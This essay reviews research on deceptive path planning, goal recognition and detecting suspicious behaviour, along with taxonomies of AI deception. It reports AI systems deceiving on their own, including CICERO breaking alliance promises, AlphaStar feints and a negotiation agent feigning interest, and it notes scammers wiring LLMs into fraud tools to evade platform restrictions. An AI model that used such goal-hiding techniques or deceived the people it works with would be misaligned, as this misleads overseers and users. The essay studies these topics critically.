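The article ends by suggesting that these mechanisms explain much of why conspiracy theories survive contrary evidence. Once an observer is nearly certain of one explanation, the next calculation starts from that certainty and gives the alternatives almost no weight. The analogy is plausible, but the article has no data on people who believe conspiracy theories. The model also leaves out other people, who may supply both the theory and reasons to distrust its critics.

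### Testing the decoy strategy on people

In *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2022), Savas, Verginis and Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin tested one of Masters and Sardina's 2017 strategies on human observers and compared it with their own planner. Their planner gives each position a score of 1 + P(real goal) − P(most likely decoy) and looks for the path with the lowest total. If the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, the score is 0.24. Positions that favour a decoy therefore have low scores, but a long detour still increases the total. A discount factor lets the user make longer detours more attractive.

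Two experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of a single path, guessed the agent's goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Every combination of method and path length had 20 participants.

The first experiment had 320 participants and used a 9 × 9 grid with two goals. It compared the new planner, the 2017 strategy of going to a decoy first, an older method from robotics, and the shortest path. Until about halfway along the path, the new planner and the decoy strategy both misled people significantly more than the other two. People guessed wrong about ten times as often with the new planner as with the shortest path.

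The second experiment had 240 participants and four possible goals, and did not test the shortest path as a separate condition. The new planner clearly beat the decoy strategy, but on this map the decoy nearest the real goal lay on the way there, so going to the decoy first produced the shortest path. The experiment shows that a badly placed decoy is useless, which also follows from the 2017 formula. Savas and colleagues describe the 2017 strategy as choosing the decoy nearest the real goal, but the formula also depends on the decoy's distance from the start and might have chosen a different decoy.

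The new planner did no better than the robotics method on participants' first guesses. But when participants also named a second choice, they more often missed the real goal in both answers with the new planner.

These results are the most direct human evidence for the decoy strategy, and they are favourable where the strategy produced a real detour. Savas and colleagues did not test the pruned search, and each experiment used only one map. The main test statistics printed for the first experiment fit the design of the second, which had three methods and 240 people, so the paper may contain a mix-up.

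### What makes people suspicious

Masters later asked when an observer begins to suspect an agent. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, a 2026 workshop paper, Masters and colleagues set out to create examples of such behaviour for training security staff and recognition programs, because few labelled recordings exist. They treat suspicion as uncertainty about an agent's motives combined with a sense of risk, so they count some of the agent's possible goals as risky, meaning the observer would want to prevent them.

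They define three kinds of behaviour:

- Obfuscation keeps a risky goal about as likely as some other goal.
- Loitering is undirected behaviour, such as pausing or retracing steps, at a distance from a risky goal close to its radius of maximum probability.
- Deception, as in 2017, keeps some other goal at least as likely as the real one.

An exact tie can count as both obfuscation and deception, but the agents in the experiment behaved differently. The deceptive planner, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace, alternates between moving towards its real goal and taking innocent-looking detours.

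The researchers recruited 30 people through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them £3 for a session that took 33 minutes on average. Each person watched 15 videos, five in each of three settings. The experiment yielded 430 valid trials. In the warehouse setting, robots pushed boxes into storage areas or out through a door. In the hospital, robots moved towards charging points or towards MRI scanners that they must not touch. In the delivery network, trucks and planes carried three chemicals that would be dangerous if they all reached the same place.

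In each setting, participants saw one agent of each designed kind, one heading directly for a safe goal and one for a dangerous goal. They could press "Suspicious" to alert security and could then press "Stop" to halt the agent. Pressing "Safe" ended the video. The table gives averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Behaviour | Pressed Suspicious | Pressed Stop | Steps before Suspicious | Actions from Suspicious to Stop | Distance from danger at Suspicious |
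|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 13.6 ± 6.5 | 0.70 ± 0.82 | 13.8 ± 2.9 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 79.1% | 30.2 ± 16.7 | 4.38 ± 7.16 | 11.6 ± 8.3 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 74.1% | 23.9 ± 10.6 | 2.55 ± 3.11 | 11.3 ± 10.8 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 22.3 ± 11.7 | 8.16 ± 9.54 | 14.6 ± 7.7 |
| Direct to dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 16.2 ± 6.6 | 2.48 ± 2.68 | 14.7 ± 7.8 |

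Masters and colleagues conclude that their designed behaviours were significantly more suspicious than the baselines. In terms of how often participants flagged each behaviour, this is true only of the safe baseline, as they flagged the direct approach to danger more often than any designed behaviour. Only loitering stayed under suspicion significantly longer than the direct approach. Deception and obfuscation did not differ significantly from it, and both spent a slightly smaller share of the whole plan under suspicion.

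Even the result for loitering is partly due to the design. A loitering agent hovers near the danger for a fixed number of steps, so the participant can wait and see for longer than with an agent that keeps going. This may be what a trainer wants from an example of suspicious behaviour, but it doesn't mean that loitering looks more threatening.

The evidence that deception delays suspicion is better, though step counts exaggerate the delay because detours make a plan longer. The paper is inconsistent about whether the effect remains after adjusting for this. It first reports that the result held when the researchers scaled the counts by plan length. Later it gives a p-value of 0.687 for the effect of behaviour after such an adjustment, which would mean no detectable effect. The test statistic reported with it would normally indicate a strong effect, so at least one of the two figures must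 be wrong.

Distance from the danger is a more useful measure, since a detour does not inflate it in the same way. Deceptive and obfuscating agents got about three steps closer to the danger than direct ones before participants flagged them, and a test combining the deceptive and obfuscating agents found a significant difference. The paper also describes the difference between deception and obfuscation in steps before suspicion as significant, but its p-value is 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

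Participants also had good reason to be suspicious. Like those in the 2021 study of deceptive reinforcement learning, they had been warned. The instructions for the robot settings said that the robots knew somebody was watching and that some might be under orders to steal or sabotage. Four of the five behaviours led towards danger, so a participant who pressed "Suspicious" every time would have been right in about 80 per cent of trials. The proportion of real threats would be much smaller for a security guard watching ordinary travellers.

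No agent loitered or took detours on the way to a safe goal. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether observers were suspicious of how the agent moved or of where it was going, or how often harmless but odd behaviour would cause false alarms. With only 30 participants and such wide variation between trials, the averages are also a poor guide to how any one observer would react.

People in preliminary tests found the delivery setting hard to follow, so the researchers slowed the animation and revised the instructions. Even then, the odds that a participant would flag a safe agent were about 46 times as high as in the hospital and 6 times as high as in the warehouse. Participants also took less time to stop loitering agents in the delivery setting, perhaps because there was too much to follow. According to the paper, loitering remained suspicious for longest across all the settings,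 but its tables pool the settings for each behaviour, so they don't show whether this was true in each one.

Masters and colleagues suggest that a loitering agent could serve as a decoy, holding an observer's attention while a second agent heads for the real goal. This would be misdirection in the magician's sense, but they have not yet tested the idea.

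## Survey, workshops and public statements on machine deception

Masters treats deception in terms of costs in her work on planning, and in terms of attention and memory in her work on magic. By 2021 other AI researchers were studying deception through logic, game theory and conversation, often with little reference to one another. That year Masters, Wally Smith, Liz Sonenberg and Michael Kirley tried to link these branches in a survey, *Characterising Deception in AI*.

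They began with Cristiano Castelfranchi's prediction, in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* (2000), that AI agents would inevitably become deceptive. He expected some agents to serve malicious owners and others to deceive for good reasons. For example, an information system might have to misinform an unauthorised user to protect confidential data.

Masters and colleagues sorted the research into five categories: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing. Well-known cases and some later ones fit these labels. The man in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, who tries to make an interrogator take him for a woman, is imitating. The agents that Liu and colleagues built to keep a reward function private are obfuscating. A magician who arranges a seemingly accidental glimpse of a planted object is tricking. An attacker who randomises its route, with probabilities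 that leave the defender at even odds, is calculating.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, a 2026 paper about a computer-game character built to deceive, gives a recent example of reframing. It reports that 95.8 per cent of the character's deception was misdirection, using true statements and strategic framing, and the rest was fabrication. Fact-checking would miss nearly all of the deception. This is one system in one game, but it gives a good reason to classify deception by how it works, as the 2021 survey does, and not by whether the statements are false.

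A survey like this can show that researchers in different branches of AI are working on the same problem, and may save them from solving it twice. It can't show how common deception is, which kind works best, or that there are exactly five kinds. The attacker with the randomised route is both obfuscating and calculating, and other researchers might have divided the kinds differently.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a later taxonomy by another group, divides deception by language models into three mechanisms: fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion. Pragmatic distortion covers misleading summaries and true claims with a misleading slant. The taxonomy also separates behavioural deception, such as an invented fact with no goal behind it, from strategic deception in pursuit of a goal. Some kinds, such as a false promise, can only be strategic. Masters had less need of this distinction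 because the designer of a planner supplies its goal. The newer taxonomy also deals mostly with what a model says or leaves unsaid, so a convoy that misleads by its choice of road fits it only loosely.

### The workshops

Stefan Sarkadi, Peter McBurney, Liz Sonenberg and Iyad Rahwan organised the first International Workshop on Deceptive AI, held online in August 2020. Masters was not among the organisers. In their announcement, the organisers distinguished AI tools used by deceptive people from machines that might one day deceive for reasons of their own. They expected the distinction to fade, which would make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

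Masters, then at Melbourne, organised the second workshop in 2021 with Sarkadi and Ben Wright of the US Naval Research Laboratory. In their call for papers, the International Workshop on Deceptive AI's *DeceptAI2021* (2021), they start from the position that the field has no dominant theory of deception. Their questions include what machine behaviour should count as deceptive and why researchers should or shouldn't build deceptive machines.

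Sarkadi, Wright, Masters and McBurney edited the proceedings of both workshops as *Deceptive AI* (2021), a Springer volume that includes the survey. According to the bookseller Akademika, it contains 12 papers from 16 submissions, so the editors could hardly have been very selective.

Masters later spent three years co-organising workshops at AAMAS on rebellion and disobedience in artificial agents. The subject is close to deception because an agent that departs from its instructions may try to hide it.

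### From hiding goals to exposing them

In her early papers, deception mostly protects somebody. The convoy hides its destination from an assassin, and the learning agent keeps its reward function private. Liu and colleagues point to a growing view, particularly in social robotics, that deception often benefits the deceived as well as the deceiver. They use Bell and Whaley's morally neutral definition of deception as "the distortion of perceived reality". This definition can also apply when the observer is a program with no beliefs in the ordinary sense, whereas the usual definition in psychology requires a false belief.

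The mathematics is equally neutral, because a planner that hides a convoy from an assassin could also help the assassin evade the convoy's guards. Masters's later work is mainly meant to help people who, like the guards, might be deceived.

Her move in this direction passed through research on trust. Between 2022 and 2024, according to King's College London, she and Sachini Weerawardhana investigated what persuades people to trust systems they have never used or heard of. She then won the intelligence community fellowship, for the period 2024 to 2026. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK IC Postdoctoral Research Fellowships 2024* describes its subject as strategic deception, meaning deliberate deception as a means to an end. It leaves out accidents and white lies. The project had three aims:

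- Identify and formalise the mechanisms that deceive people, drawing on the methods of military strategists, advertisers and stage magicians, and verify that they work.
- Develop a human-like goal-recognition system that, when exposed to deceptive behaviour, "believes" what a person would believe.
- Develop a behavioural deception filter, which runs the human-like system, examines how it reached its conclusion, and filters out mechanisms that may have manipulated it.

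The human-like system continues Masters's work on extended goal recognition, and the filter adds a second stage. In her earlier test with a zigzagging agent, the extended model became almost certain of the wrong goal. In a case like this, the filter could trace the false confidence to the way the model carries earlier beliefs forward and discounts moves that contradict them, then remove that effect so that the system considers the real goal again.

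But an honest agent that wandered along the same path would produce the same numbers. The filter might show that a conclusion depends on a human weakness, but not that anyone exploited it on purpose. Since the project is about deliberate deception, it would also need evidence of purpose, such as a benefit to the agent or a pattern over several encounters.

The human-like system also indicates what the deceiver hopes and expects people to believe. The Royal Academy of Engineering says intelligence and surveillance staff could use this to let an adversary think a deception has worked when it hasn't, which it calls "deceiving the deceiver". For example, if an intruder feints towards the north door of a building while planning to enter by the south, the guards could send a conspicuous patrol to the north door and quietly wait at the south one.

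This is more ambitious than detection because the guards must work out both the intruder's real goal and what response the intruder expects to see. If the filter mistakes a genuine approach to the north door for a feint, the guards will only pretend to defend the door they need to protect. The Academy's description is a plan for the research, so it is evidence of what Masters intended, not of whether the filter works.

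### A detector that can be fooled

Masters developed the idea with Kuhn and Luff in a five-page conference paper, *Towards a framework for detecting deceptive contextual and behavioural signals* (2025). They adapt the forensic science principle that every contact leaves a trace. In deception, they argue, the trace is often conduct that exploits how the target forms beliefs. A deceiver has some model of the target and exploits particular features of the target, so an investigator who knows those features knows what to look for.

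They propose a framework for an AI system that would be "capable of detecting deception because it is capable of being deceived". An ordinary goal-recognition program processes everything it can detect, so a distraction has no effect on it. The program may reach the right answer without detecting that someone tried to distract a person. A system with human-like attention would be distracted, and a record of how that happened would be evidence of the attempt.

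A system that is easy to fool also needs something like the filter, or it will be wrong in the same way as a person. The trace is also not unique to deception. A fire alarm is meant to capture attention, and a good teacher repeats a point so that students will remember it. A detector that reacts to every use of these mechanisms would accuse many honest people. Masters, Kuhn and Luff say only that deception leaves this kind of trace in many cases, and their proposal still needs testing.

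"Inside Deception: How to Exploit a Target", by Masters, Sarkadi, Tom Wallis and McBurney, considers the deceiver's side of the problem. It begins on page 47 of *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others), edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. Like the 2025 framework, the title emphasizes the target and what makes it exploitable. At three pages, the paper is better read as an argument for studying deception from the inside than as a method for detecting it.

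In their introduction, the editors, Alon and colleagues, observe that cognitive scientists treat a bias as evidence of how the mind works, while engineers treat it as an error to correct, which helps to explain why this approach is unusual. They think engineers should take more notice of the advantages of human bias, which can build trust and save time. Masters wants it in a machine for a more specific reason, because her detector needs human errors to recognise an attempt to cause them. The editors also suggest that human-like social intelligence perhaps shouldn't be the ultimate goal for AI. Her proposal is compatible with that view because it uses human-like errors for detection and doesn't depend on their being desirable in AI generally.

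### Her comment on the AI Safety Summit

The UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Masters responded in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (23 November 2023). She thought the biggest current threat from AI was that it makes misinformation and disinformation easier, whether intentionally or accidentally.

She saw the companies themselves as a greater danger. She thought it served the leading developers to mystify non-specialists, overclaim what their products could do and hype the dangers, so that they would keep control of future decisions. She accused them of "oiling up to pretend that only they can protect us from the AI beast".

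Raquel Iniesta, a King's researcher in statistical learning for medicine, was more positive than Masters and thought the summit had beaten expectations. She welcomed the agreement to test advanced models before release, the plan for a UK AI Safety Institute and the proposal for an international panel free from political interference. These measures at least partly address Masters's worry, because they give people outside the companies a role in judging the risks. Mercedes Bunz, a professor of digital culture at King's, was closer to Masters, complaining that the UK was leaving businesses to do work that the government should do.

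Masters's concern about AI-assisted deception has held up well. Investigators for C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about their tools. They found that a network of obscure companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for running scams and getting round platform restrictions. Reported fraud losses in the United States rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024, but these totals don't show how much of the increase was due to AI. Fraud is also only one kind of disinformation, and evidence that it is serious doesn't show that it is the biggest threat.

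Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, had already collected cases of AI systems that learned to deceive, which make it harder to claim that the dangers are mainly hype. One was CICERO, which Meta built to play the alliance game *Diplomacy* and trained to be "largely honest and helpful". Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there. Park and colleagues found this and other deceptions in the game records, and said that Meta's published paper had not reported them.

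The CICERO case supports Masters's charge of overclaiming, since the developer had overstated its product's honesty. But it counts against the idea that warnings about AI serve only the companies that issue them, because this warning came from outside the company and embarrassed it. Her point about motive still holds, since a company can benefit from a warning that is true, and that is a good reason to have someone else check its safety claims.

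### What counts as deception

Masters and Sardina's 2017 definition of a deceptive step depends only on how the observer rates the goals at that moment, so it doesn't require the agent to intend or gain anything.

The 2017 definition makes deception easy to calculate, but it includes a lot of innocent behaviour. In the 2017 tests, even ordinary optimal paths usually counted as deceptive early on, although the route-finding program wasn't designed to hide anything. The fellowship's focus on strategic deception takes purpose into account again. A guard cares whether a traveller is trying to mislead, so the 2017 definition is better suited to designing deceptive routes than to deciding whether to accuse someone of deception.

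Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some aim other than telling the truth. An AI system doesn't need literal beliefs or goals to meet this definition. Its behaviour must regularly tend to create false beliefs and make sense as a way of promoting some other result, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. An innocent traveller on the optimal route would not qualify. An agent that keeps the observer guessing between two goals probably wouldn't either, because uncertainty isn't a false belief. Masters and Sardina count that agent as deceptive, but Price, Masters and colleagues do not in their 2023 paper.

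The definition in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), comes from the study of signals between animals. A sender produces a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so.
- The action is a reasonable response to the receiver's belief.
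- The receiver's belief differs from the sender's.

The convoy can meet all three. Its route is the signal, the assassin's controller reasonably decides to wait, and waiting keeps the VIP alive. Chen and colleagues describe deception in general as causing false beliefs, but their formal definition allows the receiver's belief to be true as long as the sender believes something else. A dealer who sold a painting as genuine while thinking it was a forgery would be deceptive under the formal definition, even if the painting was genuine.

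None of the three definitions requires proof that a machine intended to deceive. They differ more in purpose. Masters and Sardina needed a test that a planner could apply at every point on a map. The definitions in the surveys are for recognising deception in systems whose developers had not asked for it and had often tried to prevent it.

Programmed and learned deception can look much the same. Masters and Sardina programmed agents to feint towards decoys on *StarCraft* maps. Park and colleagues report that AlphaStar, a DeepMind system trained to play *StarCraft II*, learned on its own to send forces to one area as a distraction and attack elsewhere. Chen and colleagues mainly explain deception as a result of flawed incentives, though they also discuss reinforcement learning with deception built in as an alternative perspective. They claim that systems with enough capability and incentive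 will inevitably deceive when conditions trigger it. This echoes Castelfranchi's prediction, but a collection of cases can show only that such deception happens, not that it is inevitable.

Park and colleagues describe an AI system that researchers at Meta trained to play a negotiation game with people. Although nobody had requested deception, the system learned to feign interest in items it had no use for, so that it could later appear to compromise by giving them up.

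Masters's observer needs a list of possible goals to choose from. When a person has built the deceptive planner, the real goal is a place on the map or a known reward function, and a sensible observer can usually include it on the list. This is also true in the negotiation game, where the agent's goals can involve only the items on offer. But when a general-purpose model has learned during training to deceive, even its developers may not know which goals to list.
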